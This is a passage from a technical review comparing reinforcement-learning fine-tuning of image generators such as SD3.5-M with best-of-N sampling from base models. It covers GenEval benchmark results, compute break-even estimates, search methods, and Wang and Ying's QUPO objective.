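FLUX.1-dev, another public image generator, gave similar results. On the same 398 prompts, a single image was correct 46.0% of the time before RL and 70.3% after. The exchange rate with a perfect picker was 6.4, and best-of-16 with the real picker fell 8.1 points short. Most of that gap again came from position prompts, where it was 29.1 points, compared with 2.9 on the others. But Bhatnagar had not carried out the planned human check of these images, and scoring with the vision-language judge alone shows no gap here either. The FLUX base model also kept its default guidance scale, which may not be the best for best-of-N.

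The result holds for a second RL method. DiffusionNFT trained SD3.5-M on five rewards, including GenEval, and produced a model that needs no guidance. This model gets 63.5% of the prompts right with a single image, and the exchange rate with a perfect picker is 5.2 base images per RL-tuned image. When the real picker chooses from 16 base images, the score is 4.7 points lower than the RL-tuned model's.

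A Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained without the KL penalty did worse than the main checkpoint. A single image from it was correct for 58.1% of the prompts, about the same as best-of-16 from the base model. On position prompts, where the base model is weak, it was nearly as accurate as the main checkpoint (73.7% against 78.2%), but on the other prompts it fell further behind (54.2% against 66.1%). The two training runs may have differed in length or in other ways, so this comparison is not a controlled test of the penalty.

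Bhatnagar tested text rendering with 200 prompts, using the version of SD3.5-M that Flow-GRPO had trained to draw signs. Half of the prompts asked for longer texts than any used in training. The RL-tuned model drew the whole text correctly in 57.5% of its images, compared with 32.8% for the base model.

An operator can run a very good picker for this task, a program that reads the sign and compares it with the requested text. The same program served as the RL reward. With it, the base model needed 5.6 draws to match one RL image, not far above the 3.3 it needed with a perfect picker. With the general vision-language picker, it did not match an RL image within 32 draws. These results depend on a single automatic judge, and in a hand check, about one in five of the images it accepted was wrong. Still, they suggest that the base model falls short on the main task, outside position prompts, largely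 because good pickers are lacking.

### When training pays for itself

Let H be the processor-hours of training, g the seconds needed to generate one image and s the seconds the picker needs to score it. Training pays for itself after

3,600 · H / (N · (g + s) − g)

prompts. At the speeds Bhatnagar measured, one RL image saves about 27 seconds per prompt over best-of-16. For 1,000 hours of training, that gives 3,600,000 / 27, or about 134,000 prompts.

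The training time is less certain. The owner of the Flow-GRPO code says the GenEval run took about 2,000 hours on a processor similar to the A100, which raises the number to 267,000 prompts.

Newer methods need far less GPU time. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) brought SD3.5-M to a GenEval score of 0.95 in about 90 hours on the faster H100. Flow-GRPO uses the probability of every noisy step, whereas Choi and colleagues estimate the probability of the finished image directly, by adding noise to it and measuring how well the network predicts how to remove that noise. Training can then use the ordinary deterministic sampler and discard the intermediate steps. Even if each H100 hour counts as three A100 hours, as Bhatnagar assumes, the tuned model saves as much GPU time as its training used after about 36,000 prompts.

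Choi and colleagues also report that their method is 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. That implies about 414 H100 hours for Flow-GRPO, or about 1,240 A100 hours at the same conversion, well below the 2,000 hours that the code's owner gives. At 1,240 hours, Flow-GRPO breaks even after about 166,000 prompts.

The number of prompts needed to make up for the training time changes just as much with the number of images that RL replaces. The picker can score rough previews after 16 of the 40 steps, and the generator then finishes only the best two images. This was as accurate as full best-of-16 with 53% of the compute, which would double the number of prompts needed to about 270,000 per 1,000 hours of training. However, Bhatnagar chose that setting after seeing the test results, and the setting fixed in advance, which used less compute, lost 7.2 points of accuracy. A user who picks from the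 images by eye and doesn't specify positions in the prompt needs only about three images. RL then saves 3.5 seconds per prompt, so it takes about a million prompts to make up for 1,000 hours of training.

On position prompts, the number of prompts served hardly matters, because 16 base images do not replace one RL image. In the first human check, the image the picker chose from 16 base images was correct for 49% of these prompts, while the single RL image was correct for 86%. Once the model has been trained, generating the single RL image also takes about a sixteenth of the compute per prompt.

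## Twenty prompts that only the RL-tuned model solved

On position prompts, one image from the RL-tuned model beats the best of 16 from the base model, but the base model might catch up with many more tries. Bhatnagar therefore counted the prompts that each model solved at least once in 128 tries. The RL-tuned model alone solved 20 of the 398 prompts, and the base model alone solved 3. Both models solved 362, and neither solved the remaining 13.

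Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in language models. But their main comparison allowed up to 8,192 tries per question, and a lead at 128 tries may not hold with that many.

### How the count worked

Each model generated 32 images for every prompt. If either model got four or fewer right, each generated another 96. This happened for 156 prompts, which Bhatnagar calls the hard prompts. On the others, both models had already succeeded at least five times.

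One wrong verdict from an automatic judge can make it look as if only one model solved a prompt, or hide a prompt that only one model did solve. So a person checked the images the judges had accepted from the apparently successful model until finding a correct one. The same person then checked the picker's ten top-ranked images from the other model, in case the judges had missed a success.

A second person checked the same images in random order and agreed on 50 of the 55 prompts that needed checking by hand. The disagreements on the other five were about how to read a colour or a count, such as whether the light red flesh of a cut watermelon is pink. After a third person joined and all three agreed on written rules, the count was 20 prompts against 5. By then the labellers knew which images were in dispute, so this count is not independent of the first. RL's lead is unlikely to be due to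 chance under either count (p < 0.001 for 20 against 3, and p = 0.004 for 20 against 5).

A prompt counts as solved after a single confirmed image, so the RL-tuned model may be unreliable on some of the 20. Four of them specify a number for each of two kinds of object, such as four handbags and four bowls. On prompts of this type, the automatic judges accept only 16.1% of the RL-tuned model's images. Three prompts were solved only by the base model. One is of the same type, with four skateboards and two baseball bats, and the other two specify a colour for each of three objects.

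### What 1,024 tries changed

Bhatnagar then drew 896 more base images for each of the 20 prompts, bringing the total to 1,024 per prompt. The base model solved 10 of the prompts, including all three whose objects the GenEval reward cannot recognise. The planned test was whether more than half of the prompts would stay unsolved, and exactly half did. With only 20 prompts, the true share that the base model can solve in 1,024 tries could be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

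Eight of the ten unsolved prompts combine a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza, a blue fork right of a pink couch and a black oven right of a blue banana. One of the other two describes three oranges and four apples, and the other describes a red microwave, a brown broccoli and an orange tennis racket. The base model solved three prompts that combine a position with colours, including a brown dining table above a purple microwave, so it can sometimes produce such combinations.

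The highest success rate p that would still give no correct image in 1,024 tries 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^1,024 = 0.05

which gives p = 0.0029, or about one image in 340. This is the upper 95% bound for each of the ten prompts.

The bound holds only if no correct image was missed, but a person checked only the images that both judges had accepted. In the first human check, the detector judge accepted 61% of the base model's correct images on prompts that specify a colour. If the judges accepted 60% of the correct images here, the bound rises to about 0.5%.

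The base model's results on the 20 prompts fit two explanations equally well. It may have the same success rate on all of them, about one in 1,300. In that case, 896 further tries per prompt would solve half of them on average, as happened, and another 3,072 would solve about nine of the remaining ten. The base model's results on ProRL's graph-colouring puzzles followed a similar pattern. Alternatively, the base model may succeed once in a few hundred tries on the ten prompts it solved and practically never on the other ten. Telling these explanations apart would take several thousand more images per prompt.

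It is also unfair to compare the ten unsolved prompts with the three that only the base model had solved, because the RL-tuned model did not get 1,024 tries on those three and might have solved some of them.

The practical limit for a user comes much earlier, because a person or a model has to find a correct image among the samples. On the 156 hard prompts, at least one of 128 base images was correct 76.9% of the time, according to the automatic judges. When the vision-language picker chose one of those 128, its choice was correct only 30.9% of the time, less than the 36.1% for a single RL image.

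### How unevenly the odds rose

Exact reweighting with a fixed KL penalty multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt. Bhatnagar tested this prediction by comparing the two models on 32 images per prompt, with the base model at its usual guidance scale of 4.5. If k of the 32 images are correct, the estimated odds are

(k + 0.5)/(32 − k + 0.5)

The added halves keep the odds finite when all or none of the images are correct. For example, if a prompt goes from 2 correct images to 20, its odds increase by a factor of 20.

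The average factor was 6.1, but it varied between prompts, and sampling noise explains only 31% of that variation. The odds tended to rise more on prompts where the base model was weaker. A constant factor of 6.1 would give the RL-tuned model an accuracy of 61.5%, but it reached 68.0%. Part of this 6.5-point gap comes from the estimation method, since the prediction also fell 1.7 points short when Bhatnagar simulated a model with a constant factor and analysed it in the same way.

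Mroueh's formula for GRPO, in which rare successes are reinforced more strongly, fitted the results for individual prompts worse than the constant factor did. The averages for two prompt types suggest why. A single image from the base model is correct 14.2% of the time on prompts that combine colours with a position, and 9.9% of the time on prompts with two kinds of object to count. RL raises the first figure to 73.4%, multiplying the odds of success by about 17, but raises the second to only 16.1%, multiplying the odds by less than 2. No rule that depends only on the base model's success rate can explain such different gains from such similar starting points.

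Quirks of the training reward cannot explain most of the gain either. On prompts with objects that the GenEval detector recognises, log-odds rose by an average of 2.23 when scored by the training reward and 1.90 when scored by the study's two judges, which were not used in training. About 85% of the gain therefore carried over to the independent judges.

### Repaired seeds and the first eight steps

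The two models start from the same noise when given the same seed, so RL's effect on individual images can be traced. Bhatnagar found that the RL-tuned model produced a correct image for 51.7% of the seeds where the base model had failed, and a wrong one for 7.7% of the seeds where the base model had succeeded. The second figure is low partly because most of the base model's successes come from prompts that are easy for both models.

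Bhatnagar found no sign that RL was more likely to repair failed images that were nearly right. The test compared the scores that one judge had given to failed base images for the same prompt. Images from seeds that RL later repaired scored higher than those from seeds it did not repair in 50% of the comparisons, the rate expected by chance. A judge's score is only a rough measure of how close an image is to being right, so RL may still have repaired some nearly right images.

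A further experiment tested where in the denoising process the gain arises. On 33 prompts where RL had brought a large gain, one model began each image and the other finished it. When the RL-tuned model took the first 8 of the 40 steps and the base model took the other 32, 89% of the gain remained. When the base model took the first 8 steps and the RL-tuned model took the rest, only 30% remained. Half of the gain was already present after three or four steps.

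At that point the image is still almost pure noise. The noise level t is about 0.97 after three and a half steps and about 0.92 after eight, and only the coarse layout has begun to settle. Guidance takes effect later. When Bhatnagar switched it off after 8 steps, only 36% of its benefit remained, so not every improvement to the sampler takes effect early.

On these prompts, the base model can draw the requested objects once the layout is in place. It rarely starts with a suitable layout, and RL changes how often it does. This fits the large gains on position prompts, where the layout is usually all that is wrong. Because Bhatnagar chose the 33 prompts for their large gains, the result may not hold for prompts on which RL adds little.

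### New ability or favoured prompt types

Much of the unevenness comes from the training prompts, which favoured positions and never included counts of two kinds of object. Training the same base model on other prompts would probably have produced a different pattern. Uneven gains alone are therefore weak evidence that RL taught the model something it could not do before.

The eight prompts with positions and colours that the base model never solved are harder to dismiss. No training prompt asked for both in the same picture, so the RL-tuned model had to combine skills it had learned separately. If its success rate on these eight prompts is near the average for the type, 73.4%, then RL multiplied the odds of success by more than 500, far above a factor of six, even if the base model's success rate is as high as the looser bound of 0.5%.

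Yet such a jump can come from much smaller changes. Suppose a prompt has three requirements, such as the colour of the laptop, the colour of the pizza and their positions, and the base model meets each one 10% of the time, independently of the others. It then meets all three once in 1,000 tries. Multiplying the odds of each requirement by six raises each success rate to 40% and the joint rate to 6.4%, a 68-fold increase in the joint odds. Raising each rate to 90% gives a joint rate of 73%. The RL-tuned model would then usually draw a picture that the base model almost never draws, although the base model could already meet each requirement separately.

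Nobody has measured these separate rates for the eight prompts, so the numbers are only an illustration. If the real rates are similar, RL has usefully extended what the model can produce by making skills it already had reliable enough to work together. RL would have taught the model a new skill only if the base model also failed at one of the parts, which is unlikely because it succeeded on simpler position and colour prompts.

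### Searching over the starting noise

Best-of-N draws each image independently, without using earlier images to guide later ones. A better search method might find correct images that best-of-N misses, in which case the comparison with RL would underestimate the base model.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to search. The first is best-of-N, which they call random search. The second, zero-order search, starts from one noise, tries a few others close to it, moves to the one whose image the picker chooses, and repeats. The third, search over paths, works on half-finished images. It adds a little fresh noise to each in several ways, denoises the results somewhat further than before, and keeps the versions the picker selects.

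They tested all three with FLUX.1-dev on 200 varied prompts, giving each search as much computation as generating 96 images would take. A language model graded the final pictures from 0 to 100. Best-of-N had the highest grade with each of the four pickers. With the best picker, it scored 88.2, compared with 87.3 for zero-order search, 86.8 for search over paths and 84.3 for no search. The differences are small, and the grade averages five qualities, including originality and emotional effect, so it is a poor test of whether objects are in the right place.

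On a benchmark of composition, Ma and colleagues used only best-of-N, with as much computation as it takes to generate 64 images, and their best picker raised the score for spatial relations from 0.24 to 0.32. Flow-GRPO raised SD3.5-M's score for such relations from 0.28 to 0.54, using a single image rather than best-of-N. The comparison is rough because the base models and benchmark versions differ, but it agrees with what people saw on Bhatnagar's position prompts.

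Comparisons between searches often count only how many times the image network runs. This leaves out the picker's running time, which favours methods that use the picker often. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) measured elapsed time instead. With a small model, a search that drops and branches half-finished images was slightly ahead of best-of-N when both had the same large number of network runs, but behind it when both had the same time. The paper found that the time was better spent on a version of best-of-N that fits in more candidates. This version makes many quick drafts by shortening and simplifying the denoising, selects one and finishes only that one at full quality.

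Bhatnagar tried one search of each kind on SD3.5-M, at about the cost of best-of-16. The first started 32 images, let the picker score rough previews after 16 of the 40 steps and finished the best four. The second was a noise search. It began with four images and then ran three rounds of four more, each starting from

√(1 − λ²) · z + λ · ε

where z is the noise of the best image so far, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and λ sets the distance between the old noise and the new. The square root keeps the overall strength of the noise unchanged, which the network needs. At λ = 1, the search is ordinary best-of-16. Bhatnagar used 0.5, the value that had worked best on separate prompts.

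The noise search and the preview search each produced a correct image for 60.6% of the prompts, 1.8 points more than best-of-16 and about 7.5 points less than a single image from the RL-tuned model. The interval for the noise search's gain over best-of-16 runs from -1.7 to 5.3 points. On position prompts, the noise search reached 48.1%, the preview search 44.3% and best-of-16 40.3%, compared with 78.0% for a single image from the RL-tuned model.

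Both searches use the same picker as best-of-16, so they share its mistakes. A noise search also works only if images generated from noise near a promising starting point are better than average, and the picker must be able to detect that. If none of the early images has the right layout, the search may settle near one that the picker scores highly for some other reason. A better picker could therefore improve these searches more than a better way of moving through the noise.

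Search methods such as best-of-N can also be applied to an RL-tuned model. Ma and colleagues tried best-of-N on a version of Stable Diffusion XL that had been fine-tuned on human preferences, though not with RL in the sense used here. Fine-tuning raised its score on a model of human preference from 22.39 to 22.54, and adding best-of-N raised it to 23.54. Giving search only to the base model shows how much of the gain from tuning sampling can replace, but not what the two methods achieve together.

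### Correcting an image step by step

Much larger gains come from revising a picture instead of starting again. In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, the critic, to compare an ordinary generated image with the prompt and write an editing instruction, for example to hide the mouse behind the key. An image editor makes the edit, and the critic evaluates the result. The critic can then request another edit, return to the previous image, start afresh or stop.

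They compared this method with best-of-N on prompts that combine five to seven requirements, such as objects, colours, styles and spatial relations. The generator was Qwen-Image, a public model. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which every requirement was met. Each call is one use of the generator or the editor.

| Calls | Best-of-N | One image, revised repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
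| 2 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| 4 | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 60.0 |
| 16 | 52.1 | 69.2 |

Eight calls with revision achieved more than sixteen separate images. Two images revised eight times each reached 69.6%, about the same as one image revised sixteen times. On a separate benchmark, combining revision with parallel images over eight calls raised the score for spatial relations from 82.3 to 89.4 out of 100, and for relations in depth from 63.1 to 76.9. It made no difference to colour prompts, which Qwen-Image already handled well.

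The earlier example with three requirements shows why revision can be much more efficient. If each requirement has a 10% chance of being met in every try, independent draws need 1,000 images on average to satisfy all three. An editor that succeeds 10% of the time on one requirement, and leaves the others alone, needs about ten tries for each, or 30 in total. This works only if the critic detects each success and the editor does not spoil what was already right. On a sample of prompts, the success rate ranged from 66.3% with the weakest of four critics to 74.0% with the best.

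The judges in these tests were language models too, but people also preferred the revised images. On 150 prompts, raters chose the revised image 58.7% of the time and the best-of-N image 41.3%. The budget in the table doesn't count the critic's work, so best-of-N would have compared better if Jaiswal and colleagues had matched running times, as Rawal and colleagues recommend.

These results weaken the practical case for RL on complicated prompts, because a user may be able to get the picture without it. They are weaker evidence about what the base model can do, because the critic has information about layout that the generator may lack, and the editor has had its own training. Jaiswal and colleagues did not test SD3.5-M. If their method turned one of its images into a green laptop left of a pink pizza, all the models involved would have contributed, and the base model's own chance of drawing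 that picture from noise would still be unknown.

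## Reinforcement learning and the best images at large sample sizes

With 128 tries per prompt, Bhatnagar's RL-tuned model solved more prompts than the base model. Wang and Ying also drew 128 images per prompt from SD3.5-M and from RL-tuned versions of it, but they used different prompts, and the base model did better. They grade images on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong, and they attribute the opposite result to how training affects the rare, highest-scoring images.

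### Which images decide the best of N

We can rank all the images a model could draw for one prompt by reward, with a rank u that runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The quantile Q(u) is the reward at rank u. For example, Q(0.5) is the reward of the median image, and one image in a hundred scores above Q(0.99).

As in the earlier calculation of its KL divergence, best-of-N multiplies the density at rank u by N · u^(N−1). The expected reward of the best of N is therefore

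B_N = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. Now let ΔQ(u) be the RL-tuned model's quantile minus the base model's, averaged over prompts. Subtracting one expected reward from the other gives RL's lead when both models draw N images:

A_N = ∫ ΔQ(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

At N = 1 every rank has the same weight, and as N grows, the weight shifts toward the highest ranks. The winning image has an average rank of N/(N + 1), which is 0.94 for 16 images and 0.992 for 128. The top 1% of a model's images have 1% of the weight at N = 1, 15% at N = 16 and 72% at N = 128.

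Suppose that for some prompt, 75% of the base model's images score 0.1, 24% score 0.5 and 1% score 1. After RL, 10% score 0.1 and 90% score 0.6.

| N | Base model, best of N | RL-tuned model, best of N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 23 | 0.603 | 0.600 |
| 128 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

RL raised the reward by 0.5 between ranks 0.10 and 0.75 and by 0.1 between 0.75 and 0.99, but lowered it by 0.4 above 0.99. The loss above 0.99 lowers the average reward of a single image by only 0.004, so a comparison of single images would miss it. It lowers the average reward of the best image out of N = 128 by 0.29.

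These curves cross on a single prompt. With right-or-wrong scores, curves can cross only when RL helps on some prompts and hurts on others, as in the language-model studies.

### Where the lead shrinks and where it reverses

Wang and Ying tested the effect on GenEval 2, a benchmark that Kamath and colleagues built because GenEval had become outdated. Each of its 800 prompts combines roughly three to ten requirements. One describes two flamingos and five pink rabbits. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, which Bhatnagar also used as a judge, answers one question per requirement, and the probability it assigns to the right answer is the score for that requirement. The image's reward is the geometric mean of these scores, which is the n-th root of the product of the n scores. An image that scores 1 on nine requirements and 0.01 on a tenth still gets a reward of 0.63.

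They compared four RL methods, all trained on the GenEval reward: Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT, GRPO-Guard (a version of Flow-GRPO with a modified clipping rule), and AWM (which weights the model's ordinary training loss by each image's score). The last two models in the table run at a guidance scale of 1, so the table also includes the base model's results at that setting.

| Model | Guidance | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
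|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | 4.5 | 0.180 | 0.337 | 0.498 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO, released version | 4.5 | 0.235 | 0.373 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.666 |
| GRPO-Guard | 4.5 | 0.240 | 0.364 | 0.488 | 0.545 | 0.644 |
| SD3.5-M | 1 | 0.100 | 0.238 | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.606 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1 | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.415 | 0.468 | 0.561 |
| AWM | 1 | 0.204 | 0.324 | 0.439 | 0.491 | 0.581 |

Every RL-tuned model scores higher than the base model at the same guidance scale with one image, but lower with 128. The released Flow-GRPO model leads by 0.055 with one image and by 0.009 with 16, then trails by 0.002 with 32 and by 0.019 with 128. DiffusionNFT leads by 0.083 with one image and trails by 0.045 with 128. These deficits are small compared with the gain from drawing more images, since going from one image to 128 nearly quadruples the base model's score.

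The guidance scale also makes two of the RL-tuned models look better than they are. An operator would run the base model at a scale of 4.5, where a single image scores 0.180, just below DiffusionNFT's 0.183, and the base model is clearly ahead with four or more images. DiffusionNFT needs no guidance, so each of its images takes half the computation. With the same total computation, 64 guided base images score 0.630 and 128 DiffusionNFT images score 0.561.

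Flow-GRPO lost its lead sooner on ConceptMix, another benchmark of complicated prompts. With one image, Flow-GRPO scored 0.455 and the base model 0.411. With eight images the base model led by 0.674 to 0.670, and with 128 it led by 0.854 to 0.823.

The reversal also occurs in BAGEL, a single model that handles language, image understanding and image generation. Training it with UniGRPO, an RL method for such models, raised its GenEval 2 score with one image per prompt. With four images per prompt, the trained model scored lower than the base model (0.406 versus 0.419), and with 64 the gap was wider (0.689 versus 0.717).

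Two other tasks produced no reversal. In the first, Wang and Ying tested models trained to draw signs on 800 prompts with texts averaging 36 characters, about twice the length in training. RL stayed ahead up to 128 images, but its lead shrank. Some of that shrinkage was unavoidable because both models were approaching a perfect score. This ceiling effect can't explain the reversal on GenEval 2, since it can only narrow a lead and the scores there are still far below 1.

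In the second task, the researchers trained models on PickScore, a program that predicts which images people prefer, and graded them on new prompts with a different preference model, HPSv2. RL kept about the same lead over the base model at every sample size N, so training raised the scores of the best images about as much as those of typical ones. This could be because RL gave all the images a look that both preference models score highly, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

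### What the quantiles do and do not explain

On GenEval 2, RL raised most quantiles of the reward but lowered those near the top. These quantiles had to match the best-of-N curves, because the formula for A_N is an identity and Wang and Ying computed both from the same 128 images per prompt. The match is therefore not independent evidence for their account, although they present it as support. The quantiles show that the loss is among the highest-scoring images, but not what caused it.

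Exact reweighting is guaranteed not to lower any quantile or success rate only when the training reward also grades the images. This experiment trained the models with a detector-based reward on GenEval's simple prompts, then used a vision-language model to grade their images on much longer prompts. Training that raises one score can lower the other. A network that uses the same weights for all prompts can also get worse on some prompts while improving on others.

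Either cause could explain why the results differ between simple and complex prompts. On prompts with three or four requirements, all four methods made single images much better, but their advantage over the base model mostly disappeared as N grew. On prompts with nine or ten requirements, they hardly changed the score of a single image, yet all four were behind the base model at N = 128. The best images for these complex prompts come from rare draws that meet many requirements. RL seems to have made such draws rarer without improving ordinary ones.

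### When the metric picks the image

In these results, Wang and Ying select the best of N images by the same score they report. Images that the score wrongly rates highly therefore count as successes, and these errors matter more as N grows.

An appendix repeats the GenEval 2 test in two ways. In one, InternVL3.5-8B replaces Qwen3-VL-8B as both picker and grader. In the other, Qwen3.5-9B picks and InternVL3.5-8B grades. Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard fell behind the base model at large N in both, so the reversal does not depend on using the same score to pick and grade.

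The grader in both versions was still a vision-language model related to the picker. As Bhatnagar notes, InternVL3.5-8B contains a Qwen3 language model, and the developer of Qwen3 also made Qwen3.5. In Bhatnagar's human checks, vision-language judges often accepted wrong images that another such model had picked. Only the base model's images went through a picker in that study, whereas both models' images do here, so the error does not necessarily favour either model. Wang and Ying report no human labels that could show whether it does.

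### Training for the best of several images

Ordinary RL maximises the expected reward of one image, even when it draws images in groups, because it uses the group only to decide what counts as above average. Wang and Ying propose to reward the best of several images as well. Their method, Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO), maximises

Σ_k q_k · B_k, with q_k = k^α

where B_k is the expected reward of the best of k images and k runs from 1 to a limit T. With T = 1 this is ordinary reward maximisation. A larger α gives more weight to large k. For SD3.5-M they used T = 16 and α = −0.5.

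To train on this objective, they need to know how much each image contributes to the best of k. They take all possible sets of k images from the group and compute

(average best reward in sets that include the image) − (average best reward in sets that leave it out)

Suppose four images have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. For k = 1, their contributions are −0.47, −0.20, 0.07 and 0.60. The image with a reward of 0.6 is slightly above average, so training makes it more likely. For k = 2, the contributions are −0.20, −0.20, −0.07 and 0.47. The 0.6 image's contribution is now negative because pairs that include it have a lower best reward, on average, than pairs without it. Only the best image's contribution is positive. QUPO multiplies each contribution by k · q_k, sums the results over k, and uses the total in place of Flow-GRPO's normalised reward. The rest of the training stays the same.

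Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) had already derived the calculation for a single k, for language models, in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. They also proved that the contributions in a group always add up to zero, which removes a common source of noise from the updates. On one of their two models, the variance of the updates was 77.4% lower than with an earlier method whose contributions do not add up to zero. Wang and Ying acknowledge the overlap and add the mixture of several k and the tests on image generators.

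The table compares versions of SD3.5-M on GenEval 2, with the ordinary GenEval score in the last column. Wang and Ying trained the Flow-GRPO model themselves, for as long as QUPO.

| Training objective | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.180 | 0.498 | 0.685 | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.219 | 0.479 | 0.647 | 0.91 |
| QUPO with T = 1 | 0.207 | 0.501 | 0.673 | 0.79 |
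| Best of 16 only | 0.191 | 0.513 | 0.695 | 0.75 |
| QUPO with T = 16 | 0.229 | 0.533 | 0.700 | 0.88 |

The version with T = 1 is the most useful comparison because it shares QUPO's code and settings but rewards only single images. It falls behind the base model at N = 128, while the version with T = 16 does not. This is direct evidence that the training objective affects the best images. The comparison is imperfect because the weights k · q_k add up to about 44 for T = 16 and to 1 for T = 1, so the reward probably counts for more against the KL penalty when T = 16.

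QUPO prevents the reversal, but its lead over the base model shrinks from 0.048 with one image to 0.015 with 128. On ConceptMix the lead falls from 0.047 to 0.002, and on BAGEL only 0.001 is left at N = 64. The base model might overtake QUPO at sample sizes larger than those tested. At large N, the main benefit of QUPO over Flow-GRPO is therefore that training does less damage, and there is only weak evidence that its best images are better than the base model's.

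There is also a trade-off between small and large N. When Wang and Ying raised α from −1 to 0, shifting weight towards larger k while holding the total fixed, the score of a single image fell from 0.219 to 0.205 and the best of 128 rose from 0.692 to 0.701. They report one result per setting, so differences this small could partly reflect chance in training.

Stopping ordinary RL earlier did not help. An earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint with the same GenEval score as QUPO, 0.88, reached 0.632 at N = 128, below the 0.647 of the longer run and the 0.666 of the released model, whose GenEval score is 0.95. If anything, further training recovered part of an early loss, though the three checkpoints do not form a controlled series because the released model may have had a different training budget. In the language-model runs of Yue and colleagues, by contrast, performance with many tries fell as training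 went on.

QUPO's images for a prompt vary less than the base model's, but its best image out of 128 scores higher than the base model's best out of 128, so variety alone doesn't explain the results either.

### Why Bhatnagar's curves do not cross

RL's lead also shrinks in Bhatnagar's study, but it does not reverse. When both models draw k images, the lead in pass@k falls from 26.8 percentage points at k = 1 to 11.8 at k = 32 (interval 7.4 to 16.3). On the 156 hard prompts, where each model drew 128 images, RL still leads by 14.1 points at k = 128 (interval 5.1 to 23.1). Bhatnagar writes that the two studies agree about a perfect picker. They do agree that several base images can match one RL image, but they disagree about what happens when both models draw the same number of images.

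The range of N explains little of this. On GenEval 2, the released Flow-GRPO model falls behind its base model between 16 and 32 images, within the range that Bhatnagar covered for all prompts. Bhatnagar gives no overall curve beyond 32, but both models succeeded at least five times in 32 tries on every prompt outside the hard group. If both solve all of those prompts within 128 tries, RL's 14.1-point lead on hard prompts becomes an overall lead of about 5.5 points. The hand-checked counts, 382 solved prompts for RL and 365 for the base model, give an overall lead of 4.3 points. The lead could still vanish at some larger k.

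The choice of checkpoint is also an unlikely explanation. Both studies tested a Flow-GRPO model released by its developers, apparently the same one, and both generated 512-by-512-pixel images in 40 steps. Bhatnagar used a guidance scale of 7 for the base model, which was not the best choice for large k. On 87 separate prompts, a scale of 2.5 gave a pass@32 of 78.2%, compared with 75.9% for a scale of 7. Using 2.5 would narrow RL's lead by two or three points but leave most of it.

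Position prompts, on which RL is strongest, do not account for the whole lead either. By the automatic judges, the base model solves 64.6% of them within 32 tries, so RL can lead there by at most 35.4 points. They make up a fifth of the set, so they can contribute at most 7.0 points to the overall lead of 11.8. RL must therefore lead by about 6 points or more on average on the remaining prompts at k = 32.

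Some of that remainder may come from the judges. Bhatnagar counts an image as correct only if both a vision-language model and a detector accept it, and the detector favours RL. Wang and Ying use no detector. RL therefore looks better in Bhatnagar's curves than it would under a vision-language model alone. But RL also leads in the hand-checked counts, so the judges did not create its advantage at 128 tries.

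Graded rewards could also change which model leads, in either direction. In the example with rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, the graded curves cross at 23 images. If every image that scores at least 0.5 counts as correct, the base model succeeds 25% of the time and the RL-tuned model 90%, so the RL-tuned model leads at every N. If only a score of 1 counts, the RL-tuned model never succeeds and the base model leads from the first image. Wang and Ying's curves could therefore reverse because RL makes fully correct images rarer or because it makes nearly correct ones score a little lower, and the published averages do not distinguish between the two.

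The prompts are the most plausible explanation. Bhatnagar's prompts follow the same sentence templates as the RL training prompts, and even on the hard ones RL raised the single-image success rate from 5.4% to 36.1%. So a reversal takes more than prompts that are hard for the base model. On the most complicated GenEval 2 prompts, RL barely improved the single-image success rate, so it had little gain to offset any loss among the best images.

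The results for one group of Bhatnagar's prompts are more like those for GenEval 2. RL helps little when a prompt asks for specific numbers of two kinds of object, such as two flamingos and five pink rabbits. If GenEval 2 contains many such prompts, they could account for much of the reversal, but Wang and Ying split their results by the number of requirements, not by type.

A direct test would need few new images. Wang and Ying could count an image as correct only when it meets every requirement and redraw their curves as pass@k. Bhatnagar's stored images could be rescored with the graded score. If Wang and Ying's curves still crossed and Bhatnagar's still did not, the difference would probably come from the prompts. Human labels for the images picked from 128 would show whether the base model's best images on GenEval 2 are really better or only score higher.

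## Rewards that lead away from ordinary images

GenEval prompts describe ordinary pictures, such as a bench to the left of a bear. Training with other rewards has changed a generator's output so much that it is easy to tell apart from the base model's. The clearest early examples are from Black and colleagues, who tried DDPO on four rewards in 2023. They did not compare DDPO with best-of-N, so for most of these rewards nobody knows how many images the base model would have to generate to match one from the trained model.

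### What DDPO did to pictures of animals

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public model, on short prompts that name an animal. Two of the rewards were based on file size. All the images were 512 by 512 pixels, so the size of the JPEG file depended only on how well the picture compressed. Because captions almost never mention file size, a user cannot ask for it in a prompt.

When the reward favored small files, the model dropped the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. When the reward favored large files, the model added sharp edges and fine noise, which JPEG compresses badly. With further training, the animals disappeared and only noise remained.

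Best-of-N sampling could probably reduce file size somewhat, because the base model sometimes draws an animal against a plain background. If the goal were large files, it would select the images with the busiest fur and foliage, but it would hardly ever find pure noise, because the base model was trained to remove noise. Nobody has measured either effect, and even a rough estimate isn't possible because Black and colleagues report average rewards without the spread among base images.

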